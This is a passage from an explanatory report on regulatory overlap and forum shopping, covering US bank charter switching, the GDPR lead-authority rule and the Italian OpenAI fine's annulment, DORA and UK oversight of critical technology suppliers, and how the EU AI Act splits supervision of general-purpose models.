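Rosen counted 2,298 changes of federal regulator by banks between 1977 and 2003. Almost 11 per cent of banks switched at least once. About a third of the switches followed a merger, when two banks with different regulators often had to choose one. Managers gave ordinary business reasons for some of the other switches. Chase Manhattan changed the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that it could sell insurance, and HSBC's American bank changed its charter in 2004 to expand across the country more easily.

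Rosen then compared banks before and after they switched, leaving out the mergers. For switches from 1992 onwards, the yearly return on assets was 0.21 percentage points higher five years after the switch than in the year before it, relative to similar banks. The increase was about a fifth of the average return. The banks held less capital, but they did not fail more often than expected. A model based on the banks' condition before the switch predicted that 1.8 per cent of all those that switched between 1977 and 2001 would fail within five years, and 1.5 per cent did. Rosen saw this as evidence that rivalry between regulators was doing some good.

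Rivalry between regulators could help because they get the blame when a bank fails but little credit when a new product succeeds. An examiner who wants a "quiet life" (Rosen 2003, *Is Three a Crowd*) may therefore discourage safe changes. A bank that can switch regulators has some protection against this. Regulators can also specialise in different kinds of bank. The Richmond Fed gives two examples of banks choosing a regulator for reasons that have little to do with leniency. Fifth Third, which operates in many states, took a national charter in 2019 to avoid examinations state by state, while many small banks have preferred state regulators because they are closer and offer more individual attention.

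Rosen and Rezende reached different conclusions partly because they studied different years. Rosen's failure data end in 2004, after a decade in which few banks failed, whereas Rezende's include the crisis. Extra risk may not have done visible damage until house prices fell. But Rosen notes that Whalen (2002), in a paper for the OCC, had already found lower returns and higher risk at banks that changed charters.

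### Limits on switching

In 2009 American regulators agreed not to accept banks that were trying to escape serious enforcement action. Under the agreement, a regulator should consult the FDIC and, where relevant, the Federal Reserve before accepting a bank that its current regulator has rated, or plans to rate, 3 or worse. The bank should also keep its existing rating after the move, which would remove much of the benefit that Rezende measured.

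The Dodd–Frank Act generally bars a bank from converting between national and state charters while it is under a formal enforcement order over a significant problem. The bank can convert if the new regulator presents a plan to deal with the problem and the regulator that issued the order does not object within 30 days. The ban also applies to a state bank seeking a national charter if a state attorney general has taken final enforcement action against it, as the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* explains.

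A ban on switching regulators that applies only after an order can come too late. In 2008 the OCC was preparing to downgrade Colonial Bank, which had already changed regulators twice in eleven years. Colonial switched to a state charter before the downgrade and failed in 2009. The 2009 agreement covers ratings that a regulator is still planning, so it would have required consultation in such a case. The accounts of Countrywide's move also describe closer scrutiny rather than an order, so a ban like the Dodd–Frank Act's might not have stopped it.

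These limits don't change how regulators are funded. If every bank paid into a common fund, a regulator would lose no money when a bank left, though it might still be lenient for other reasons, such as concern for local jobs. Merging the regulators would end the choice, but according to Banking Dive's *Making sense of the ‘crazy quilt’ of financial regulators*, banks have resisted that because they value being able to switch between national and state charters.

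### Could an AI provider do the same?

Forum shopping is possible only if firms have a real choice between regulators, the regulators differ in strictness, and the benefit of moving exceeds the cost. It is most likely to persist if a regulator gains from attracting firms, because that regulator then has a reason to stay lenient. Countrywide's move met all three requirements, and its new regulator gained from attracting firms.

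Company A, the provider in the earlier example, usually needs no charter to offer a model, so it cannot change regulators in the same way. But it could move its tool for water companies into a subsidiary. If the water regulator had powers only over the company selling the tool, it could question the subsidiary but not the part of the group that could repair the model. Creating a subsidiary costs little, and the move would work even if no regulator was trying to attract firms. It would achieve nothing, however, if the law also placed duties on the model's developer.

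Company A's choice of country is closer to a bank's choice of charter, especially where that country's authority takes the lead for others, as under EU data protection law. The authority may receive no fees from Company A, but the country gains jobs and tax revenue. The rotation study suggests that these gains could make the authority more lenient, since state examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high. Moving hundreds of engineers costs far more than changing a bank charter, although a company opening its first office in a region can choose freely. The choice also matters less if each country applies its own rules to any product used there.

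The easiest thing for a firm to change is how it describes its product. Company A could call its chat assistant a budgeting aid rather than a source of financial advice, even if customers asked it which loan to take. As with the SEC and Cboe's options, that description could affect which regulator was responsible. It might also leave the product with no specialist regulator, which would be a gap in oversight rather than a move to a more lenient regulator. A financial regulator could prevent this if its powers depended on what the assistant did for customers. Even without such powers, a consumer protection authority could still act on misleading answers about loans.

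## What happens when one regulator leads for all the others?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a company that operates across Europe usually answers to one lead authority, the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok run their European businesses from Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on cases involving them that affect people across the EU.

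The rule spares these companies from dealing separately with authorities in the EU's 27 member countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It also makes people in all 30 countries depend on how quickly and strictly one authority acts.

### From complaint to decision

Suppose Company A runs its European business from Dublin. A woman in Madrid deletes her conversations with its chat assistant, then discovers that the company has kept them. She complains to the Spanish data protection authority.

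The authorities must first identify the lead, which depends on where the company has its main establishment. This is normally its central office in the EU. In 2024, however, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, concluded that a company has no main establishment in the EU if it decides outside the EU how and why to use personal data. Such a company has no lead authority, as Zallone (2026) explains in *L'Europa val bene una birra*. Company A would therefore have a lead authority in Dublin only if its office there had the power to make these decisions.

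If Ireland is the lead, it investigates and sends a draft decision to Spain and the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to object, and must explain what is wrong with the draft and why it matters for people's rights. If nobody objects, Ireland adopts the decision. Otherwise it can revise the draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB. The EDPB has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in complex cases. If it misses that deadline, it can decide by a simple majority. Ireland must then issue a final decision that follows the EDPB's ruling.

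This gives the other authorities more influence than British regulators have over each other's competition cases. The CMA can decide that Ofcom should take a case, but it cannot tell Ofcom what to conclude. The EDPB leaves the case with the Irish regulator but can overrule it on whether the company broke the law and whether to impose a fine.

An authority that cannot wait may take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. If it wants longer-lasting measures, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent decision, which takes two weeks. Norway used this procedure in 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The EDPB then told Ireland to impose a ban across all 30 countries.

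Most cases need none of this. The authorities made 572 final decisions under the lead-authority procedure in 2025, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the EDPB did not need to issue any binding decisions. The authorities also asked each other for voluntary help 4,200 times and made 376 formal requests.

### How often did others overrule Ireland?

Regulators disagreed more in the early years. Between 2020 and 2023 the EDPB settled nine disputes over draft decisions, and eight of the drafts came from Ireland's regulator. Some of the EDPB's rulings greatly changed the outcome.

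| Case | Ireland's draft | Final decision after the EDPB's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| What WhatsApp told people about its use of their data (2021) | Fine of up to €50 million | Fine of €225 million |
| Personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram (2023) | Meta could rely on its contract with users | Meta could not rely on the contract, and fines came to €390 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the United States (2023) | Order to suspend transfers, but no fine | Order to suspend transfers and fine of €1.2 billion |

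These changes suggest that the other authorities were a real check on a lead that they considered too lenient. Ireland saw the last case differently. It thought a fine would be disproportionate on top of the order, and pointed out that only four of the 47 other authorities had asked for one. (There are more authorities than countries because Germany has several.)

Ireland also challenged the EDPB's instructions to investigate further aspects of Meta's use of data. It argued in the EU's General Court that the EDPB had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025. A lead authority therefore cannot ignore objections to its conclusions or avoid them by keeping its investigation narrow.

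The law firm McCann Fitzgerald noted that 2025 was the second year in a row without a binding decision. The EDPB considers this a sign of growing consensus, which is plausible because Ireland can now take the earlier rulings into account when it drafts decisions. Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in April 2025 over transfers of data to China, both without a formal dispute. But the TikTok case was the only large cross-border inquiry that Ireland concluded in 2025, so the other authorities had few opportunities to disagree about a major decision.

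### Delays and uncollected fines

Critics complain at least as much about how slowly Ireland decides cases. Meta reported two related data breaches in September 2018, and Ireland did not decide the cases until December 2024, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025). In another case, a person who asked Meta for a copy of their personal data in 2018 was still waiting for a final ruling at the end of 2025.

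The lead-authority procedure causes only part of the delay. In October 2019 Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. No other country had a say in the case, yet the commission did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. It would probably have been slow with some large cases even if it had never had to consult anyone abroad.

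New cases at the Data Protection Commission (DPC) also rose by 45 per cent in 2025, to 16,160, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC had 295 staff at the end of the year and a budget of €29 million to supervise some of the richest companies in the world. Companies have taken it to court more often over its cross-border inquiries.

The DPC settles most complaints without a decision. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025, companies and complainants settled 163 and only six ended in decisions, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC argues that a settlement is often the best result for the person who complained. The woman in Madrid might be satisfied once Company A deleted her conversations, but a settlement would not establish whether the company had to delete everyone else's.

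Ireland's fines are large but mostly uncollected. In 2025 it imposed €531 million, nearly half the total for all 30 countries. Almost all of that came from the TikTok case. It has imposed €4.04 billion since 2018. The privacy group noyb said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The DPC collected €125,000 in 2025, all from a public education body in Dublin.

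That comparison is somewhat unfair to the DPC, which cannot collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it. Companies have contested the largest fines, and the DPC cannot speed up the courts. Luxembourg's regulator has had similar trouble. In March 2026 a court there annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not considered whether the company was negligent. Still, a fine that a company may not pay for many years is a weaker deterrent, whoever causes the delay.

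Noyb also suspects that the DPC is too close to the companies. One of the DPC's three commissioners, appointed in 2025, used to work on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp. But the DPC has no direct financial reason to be lenient. The Irish state funds it and receives any fines, so unlike the American bank regulators, it would not lose fees if a company moved away, although Ireland would lose jobs and tax revenue.

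In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the other authorities a draft decision, with up to 12 more months in complex cases. Simple cases must take no more than 12 months. The rules apply from April 2027. Under them, Ireland would have had to produce a draft decision on Meta's data breaches within about two years rather than six. The rules do not shorten the appeals that follow a decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* also cites warnings that an earlier version of the regulation would create about ten types of procedure and slow enforcement further.

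### ChatGPT before it had a lead authority

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority. Each country's data protection authority could act to protect people in its own country. The authorities had concurrent jurisdiction under a single law, but without the British rules for deciding which regulator takes a case.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in OpenAI's service let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. On 11 April the Garante suspended the order and told OpenAI to make a series of changes, including a public information campaign.

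Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training, and introduced age checks. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts this among European regulators' clearest successes with generative AI. A single national authority had changed a general-purpose product without waiting for other regulators.

The EDPB set up a task force in April 2023 so that national authorities could share what they learned about ChatGPT. Its May 2024 report contained only preliminary views, and no authority except the Garante published a final decision on the launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The task force could tell each authority what the others were doing, which removes some of the uncertainty in the volunteer's dilemma, but it did not make any of them responsible for finishing the case.

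### How Italy lost the case

OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault and six days before the Italian ban. Ireland's DPC recognised it as OpenAI's establishment in the EU on 15 February 2024 and so became the lead authority. By then the Garante had been investigating for ten months, and it had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier.

The Garante sent Ireland its evidence on violations it considered ongoing. It kept the cases it considered finished, including OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 breach. On 2 November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and require a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It also found that OpenAI had begun training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. The Garante announced the decision on 20 December, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First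 AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first on generative AI under the GDPR.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

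The judgment relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which pending proceedings move to a new lead authority if a company acquires a main establishment during an investigation. Only a final decision fixes which authority is competent, and the Garante had not yet made one in February 2024.

The Garante replied that the opinion dealt with continuing violations. The judge disagreed, because the EDPB had written that the question arose "mainly" with such violations. The judge also thought it necessary to establish who had the power to examine a violation before examining its nature. Splitting the case could have led to two authorities working on overlapping parts of it. Other countries' authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

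None of the exceptions helped the Garante, because ChatGPT affected people well beyond Italy, Ireland had not declined the case, and the Garante was no longer using its power to take urgent temporary measures. The Garante has since "temporarily removed" its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), from its website. A single judge in a court of first instance made the ruling, so a higher court could still disagree in this case or a later one.

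### Did moving to one lead close a gap?

Before February 2024, every national authority could already act on ChatGPT. Having one lead regulator reduced the risk that OpenAI would face thirty investigations and conflicting orders, but it did not fill a gap in the law.

The move may have left no regulator able to act on what OpenAI did at the launch. *Establish, Then Escape*, a June 2026 article by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, argues that Ireland may have no power over violations that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. The GDPR gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach, so the deadline for the March 2023 breach passed a day before the Irish subsidiary existed. If they are right, the Italian court took the case away from one authority when no other could take it up.

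*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) reads the ruling differently and predicts that Ireland will take over the case. This reading is closer to the EDPB's opinion, which was meant to prevent cases where no authority considers itself the lead. OpenAI also argued in Rome that Ireland was the only competent authority, so arguing the opposite in Dublin would be awkward. But a judge in Rome cannot bind the DPC or the Irish courts, so the gap remains possible unless Ireland decides the case or the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question. Even if Ireland has the power to act, it may not use it on events that are now more than three years old.

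The rule lets companies choose which regulator leads. A company from outside the EU can launch a product, see which authorities open investigations, and then put its European headquarters somewhere else. Christakis and Monga give the example of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If it set one up a month before the first fine, the Rome court's reasoning would require every pending case to move.

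This is harder than changing an American bank charter, because the new office must actually make decisions about personal data. The case shows that a company could use the rule to escape a regulator, but there is no evidence that OpenAI chose Ireland to escape Italy. Many American technology companies were already in Ireland, and OpenAI created its subsidiary there before the Italian ban.

A company outside the system can face a separate case in every country. Appointing an EU representative does not change this, because a representative is only a contact and does not give the company a lead authority. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 for failings that included appointing an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

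The EU could prevent this gap in either of two ways. It could let an authority that has opened formal proceedings finish them for violations that ended before the company had a lead authority, which would make better use of the work already done. A US court allowed something similar when broadband moved to a new regulator in 2015, letting the FTC continue its case against AT&T over earlier conduct. Alternatively, the EU could state in law that the new lead authority has jurisdiction over earlier violations, which would keep all of a company's cases in one place.

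National authorities would keep their emergency powers under both solutions. If ChatGPT developed another serious fault, Italy could restrict it for three months even though Ireland is the lead. Three months may be long enough to get a fault fixed, as the changes of April 2023 suggest, but a temporary restriction is a poor substitute for a final decision on whether a company trained its model lawfully.

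### When the second authority applies a different law

The GDPR's lead-authority rule does not stop authorities from examining the same conduct under another law. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook, now Meta, from requiring German users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites. The Bundeskartellamt concluded that Facebook had abused its dominant position, partly because its terms did not comply with the GDPR.

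In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* that a competition authority may consider whether a company complies with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. Meta had objected that judging compliance was a matter for data protection authorities, and its lead authority was in Ireland. Access to personal data is an important part of competition between digital companies, so a competition authority that had to ignore data protection law could misjudge how they compete. However, the authority may use its conclusion about compliance only in the competition case, and it does not gain the power to enforce the GDPR.

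The court also set conditions based on the EU treaties' duty of sincere cooperation, which requires national authorities to help each other apply EU law. A competition authority's obligations depend on what the data protection authorities have already done.

| Position of the data protection authorities | What the competition authority must do |
|---|---|
| They, or the Court of Justice, have already ruled on the same or similar conduct | Accept that ruling on data protection, but draw its own conclusions under competition law |
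| They have ruled, but the scope of the ruling is unclear | Consult them to remove the doubt |
| They are investigating the conduct | Consult them, and wait for their decision if necessary |
| They are not investigating it, but the competition authority suspects a violation of the GDPR | Consult them, and continue if they do not object or reply within a reasonable time |

In 2018, the Bundeskartellamt had contacted two German data protection authorities and the Irish one. They replied that they were not investigating similar conduct and raised no objection, so the Bundeskartellamt could go ahead.

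Suppose Company A's chat assistant were dominant, and its terms required users to share their browsing history. If Ireland's data protection regulator had decided that users consented freely, the Bundeskartellamt could not find their consent invalid under the GDPR. It could still find that the browsing history gave Company A an unfair advantage over rival assistants. Company A would therefore face a single reading of data protection law, but it could lose under competition law even after winning under the GDPR.

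This leaves the competition authority with more freedom than its Indian counterpart, which had to wait for the telecoms regulator to settle the technical questions. In Europe, a data protection authority cannot block a competition case by not answering. But the court did not define a "reasonable time", so a competition authority that proceeds after three months of silence runs some risk that a judge will later decide it moved too soon.

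The Facebook case was also slow, despite consultation. It ended in October 2024, more than five years after the German order, when Meta withdrew its appeal and the Bundeskartellamt accepted the company's changes. Some of the same questions now arise under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data. In October 2025 the EDPB and the European Commission, which enforces that act, endorsed joint draft guidelines on how the act fits with the GDPR. Agreeing on such questions in advance could spare the two bodies a separate consultation in every case.

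## How do financial regulators oversee a technology supplier that many firms share?

Banks and insurers depend on a small number of technology companies that are not financial firms. For a long time, financial regulators could oversee these suppliers only indirectly, by requiring each bank to manage the risk through its contracts with them. The EU and Britain have now given financial regulators direct powers over the most important suppliers. By early December 2026, neither had used these powers on a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though EU officials think such companies are likely to qualify.

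### Why supervising each bank was not enough

Suppose 300 banks run their payments on the same cloud, and all of them plan to switch to the same second provider in an emergency. Each bank's plan looks sound to its own supervisor, but if the first cloud fails, all 300 will try to move on the same day, and the second provider may not have room for them. A small bank is also unlikely to persuade a company like Microsoft to change how it works.

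The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few suppliers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. HM Treasury (2024) described the British regime as a response to that conclusion.

Failures at suppliers are common. Failures involving third parties caused almost a third of the major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported in 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*. These third parties include other financial firms and firms' own in-house technology companies, so outside technology companies probably caused a smaller share.

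AI is adding to financial firms' dependence on shared technology suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 53 per cent of UK financial firms' "high-materiality" systems used AI from outside suppliers, as Wraight reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 about finance's reliance on a few American suppliers of AI and cloud services. It advised firms to identify where they rely on these suppliers and arrange backups with others, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

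### How the EU system works

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It assigns oversight of critical suppliers to the three European Supervisory Authorities: the European Banking Authority and its counterparts for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets.

The European Supervisory Authorities first have to decide which suppliers are critical. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities and national regulators used these registers to assess suppliers. Suppliers assessed as critical could object before the authorities made a final decision (European Supervisory Authorities (2025)).

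Reed Smith's *DORA designation and oversight of critical third party service providers* lists four criteria that a supplier must meet to be designated as critical. A large failure at the supplier must threaten financial services widely, and the firms that use it must be important. They must also rely on it for critical work and find it hard to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor counts, so Company A could qualify if banks used its model inside another company's software, even if no bank had a contract with Company A.

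The authorities then appoint a lead overseer from among themselves. They choose the one whose firms hold the most assets among the supplier's customers. If a supplier's customers were banks with €5 trillion in assets and insurers with €2 trillion, the European Banking Authority would lead. Banks hold so much of the money in European finance that this authority leads for every supplier designated so far, as the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) records.

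A technology supplier's lead overseer depends on which customers it has, so the supplier cannot change its lead overseer by moving its European headquarters, as a company can under data protection law.

A joint examination team does the detailed work for each supplier. Its members come from the three authorities and from the national regulators of the firms that use the supplier. A French banking expert and a German insurance expert can inspect a cloud provider together, so the provider does not have to explain its systems to each country separately.

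The lead overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. It can also recommend changes, such as testing backups more often. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it refuses. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer publishes the refusal.

The overseer can impose a daily penalty on a supplier that withholds documents, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. The maximum is 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €73 billion a year takes in €200 million a day, so it could pay up to €2 million a day, or about €365 million over six months, which is half a per cent of its annual turnover. The penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates fully but rejects the recommendation.

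Regulators press a supplier to follow a recommendation mainly through its customers, an approach that LexisNexis' *DORA* calls indirect enforcement. National regulators tell banks about the risks the overseer found, and the banks must take those risks into account. As a last resort, a regulator can order banks to suspend their use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risks, or to end their contracts.

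A supplier might lose far more from such an order than from the penalty. However, if hundreds of banks had to leave a cloud provider at once, the order could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent, and regulators must consider this before they act. The threat is more believable for a service that banks can do without for a while. If a regulator suspended Company A's model, for example, staff could assess loans by hand for a week, but they could not do a cloud provider's work by hand.

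### Which suppliers are on the EU list?

The three European Supervisory Authorities published their first *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) on 18 November 2025. It names 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also includes data centre operators, consultancies such as Accenture, the telecoms companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and the financial data company Bloomberg.

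No specialist AI developer is on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do sell access to AI models along with their cloud services, so the lead overseer already has some contact with companies that supply AI to banks.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A supplier can apply for designation itself, and might do so because banks could find it easier to buy from a company that regulators already examine. Designation also brings fees and inspections, however.

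The overseer's control over American companies is less certain. For Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the list names subsidiaries in Luxembourg and Ireland. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Under DORA, banks may keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The subsidiary gives the overseer an office to visit, but the engineers who update Company A's model might all work in California. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object.

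### The British regime

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee these suppliers jointly. The PRA is part of the Bank of England, so only two organisations have to coordinate.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
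| Who oversees them | One lead overseer, with a joint examination team | Bank of England, PRA and FCA jointly |
| How the overseer obtains changes | Recommendations, with pressure through customers | Binding rules for suppliers |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |

British regulators have stronger powers over the supplier itself. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that their rules cover matters such as governance and supply chains. Suppliers must also submit a self-assessment every year. The regulators can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules or restrict it from serving financial firms.

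The regulators cannot use any of these powers over a supplier until the Treasury designates it. Parliament created the regime in 2023 and the regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury took more than another year to designate the first suppliers.

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a report by members of Parliament published on 20 January, criticised the delay. The committee did not understand why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers", as quoted in Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). It wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It also found that the Bank of England and the FCA did not run AI-specific stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial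 services* (2026).

The Treasury's first four designations, of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, took effect on 13 July. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply financial firms with services such as investment software, data and payment systems. Wraight noted in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) that the government expects the total to remain small.

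The Treasury has done most of what the committee asked on cloud providers but has designated no specialist AI developer. It could argue that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are also major AI providers, but designating a company's cloud business does not automatically bring its AI models under supervision, because British oversight covers only the particular services the financial system depends on.

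The delay also shows a risk in separating the power to designate from the power to oversee. The regulators may be the first to notice that banks depend on a new supplier, but they can only recommend that the Treasury act. Ofcom would be in a similar position under the proposed changes to market referrals. But requiring the Treasury's approval may stop regulators from extending their powers to companies outside finance whenever they think it useful.

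Five of the nine suppliers on the British list belong to groups that are also on the EU list. In January 2026 the British and EU authorities signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing information about such suppliers, according to RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight*.

Suppliers on the EU list were due to begin paying for their oversight in 2026. British regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). These fees should give regulators less reason to be lenient than American bank fees do, because a supplier cannot switch to another overseer while it keeps the same customers.

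### What could these regulators do about a faulty AI model?

If Company A were a critical supplier, financial regulators could ask it directly why its update made the model treat missing numbers as zeros. One expert team could also investigate on behalf of every bank that used the model, so no single supervisor would have to pay for the whole inspection.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of suppliers' services to financial firms, which mainly means keeping those services running and restoring them quickly when they fail. Company A's problem was different, because its model answered every request on time but refused some loans for a bad reason.

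Resilience rules could still help. British rules cover how a critical supplier manages changes to its services, and the EU's lead overseer must consider service quality and data integrity as well as continuity. British regulators or the EU overseer could therefore press Company A to test each update on incomplete loan applications and to warn banks before releasing it. The bank would remain responsible for its lending, so its usual regulators, not the supplier's overseers, would examine whether it had treated a particular applicant fairly.

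A subtler fault would be harder to catch, such as the model slightly underestimating the income of self-employed people. Each bank would refuse a few more of them than before, which might look like ordinary variation, but self-employed people would have trouble borrowing from any bank that used the model. The European Central Bank's November warning covered the related danger that firms relying on the same AI make similar investment decisions. The new regimes are better suited to dealing with an outage than with a mistake that every bank makes at once.

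Their powers are also limited to finance. If Company A repaired the model for everyone, water companies would benefit from the financial regulators' work. But Company A could satisfy the financial regulators by giving banks the previous version and leave the faulty one running in the water network, where it could still cause the water main to burst.

### What if every sector copied the regime?

Health, energy and telecoms regulators could each ask for the same powers over the same supplier. Each would know things that a financial regulator does not, such as how long a hospital can manage without its scheduling system. A second or third regulator might also find faults that the first missed.

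Separate inspections would quickly become expensive, however. If inspecting Company A's model takes ten people who understand large AI models, four separate inspections would need forty. A joint inspection would need ten specialists plus two people from each of the four sectors, or eighteen in total. AI specialists may be even harder to recruit than competition specialists.

Regulators might also give contradictory orders. After the faulty update, the energy regulator might order Company A to restore the previous version immediately, while the financial regulator might forbid any further change until banks had tested it. Company A could satisfy both by running different versions for different sectors, but it would have more versions to maintain, and a fault found in one sector would reveal less about the others.

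Even with four regimes, regulators could miss an important supplier. Suppose each sector has 100 firms, and each regulator treats a supplier as critical if at least a third of the firms in its sector depend on it. Company A serves 25 firms in every sector, so none of the four regulators designates it. A rival that serves 50 banks and nobody else comes under oversight, although Company A has twice as many customers. To identify suppliers like Company A, somebody would have to add up the dependence across sectors.

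The regulators could reduce duplication by naming one lead overseer, as the EU authorities do. But DORA's formula for choosing the lead works because banks, insurers and investment firms all have assets that can be measured in euros. Regulators have no similar way to compare a bank's balance sheet with the number of patients in a hospital or homes connected to a power grid. If the formula counted only assets, a financial regulator would probably lead every time, even for a model whose most dangerous use was in hospitals. Legislators would have to choose the lead some other way, or give the job to a body that belonged to no single sector.

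## How does EU law divide a general-purpose model between the AI Office and national regulators?

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models and for the AI systems that companies build with them. Only the AI Office can enforce the duties for models. It also supervises some AI systems, mainly those made by the developer of the underlying model. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

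One product can therefore have two supervisors under the Act, one for the model and another for the system. It may have more, because the Act leaves data protection and consumer protection law in place. For example, a data protection authority can still investigate a chat assistant that the AI Office supervises.

### Duties on models and duties on systems

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The most advanced models may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting outside human control. Providers of these models must assess and reduce those risks, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

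The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order the provider to correct problems. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Office's authority over models as "sole", so national authorities cannot enforce these duties.

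The duties the Act imposes depend on what an AI system does. It bans a few harmful practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and requires chat assistants to tell people they are dealing with AI. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include tools that judge whether someone can repay a loan or keep a water supply safe. Providers of these systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible.

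The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament approved the delay and other amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

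None of the duties on models requires a model to handle missing numbers correctly, so Company A's faulty update might not break any of them. The rules on systemic risk cover much larger harms than odd loan refusals and a burst main. The AI Office would have a better case under the duty to inform, which requires Company A to keep the bank and the phone company up to date on the model's limitations. Company A may have failed to do so. In the EU, an authority does have power over the model itself, but only to enforce existing duties.

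### Who supervises an AI system?

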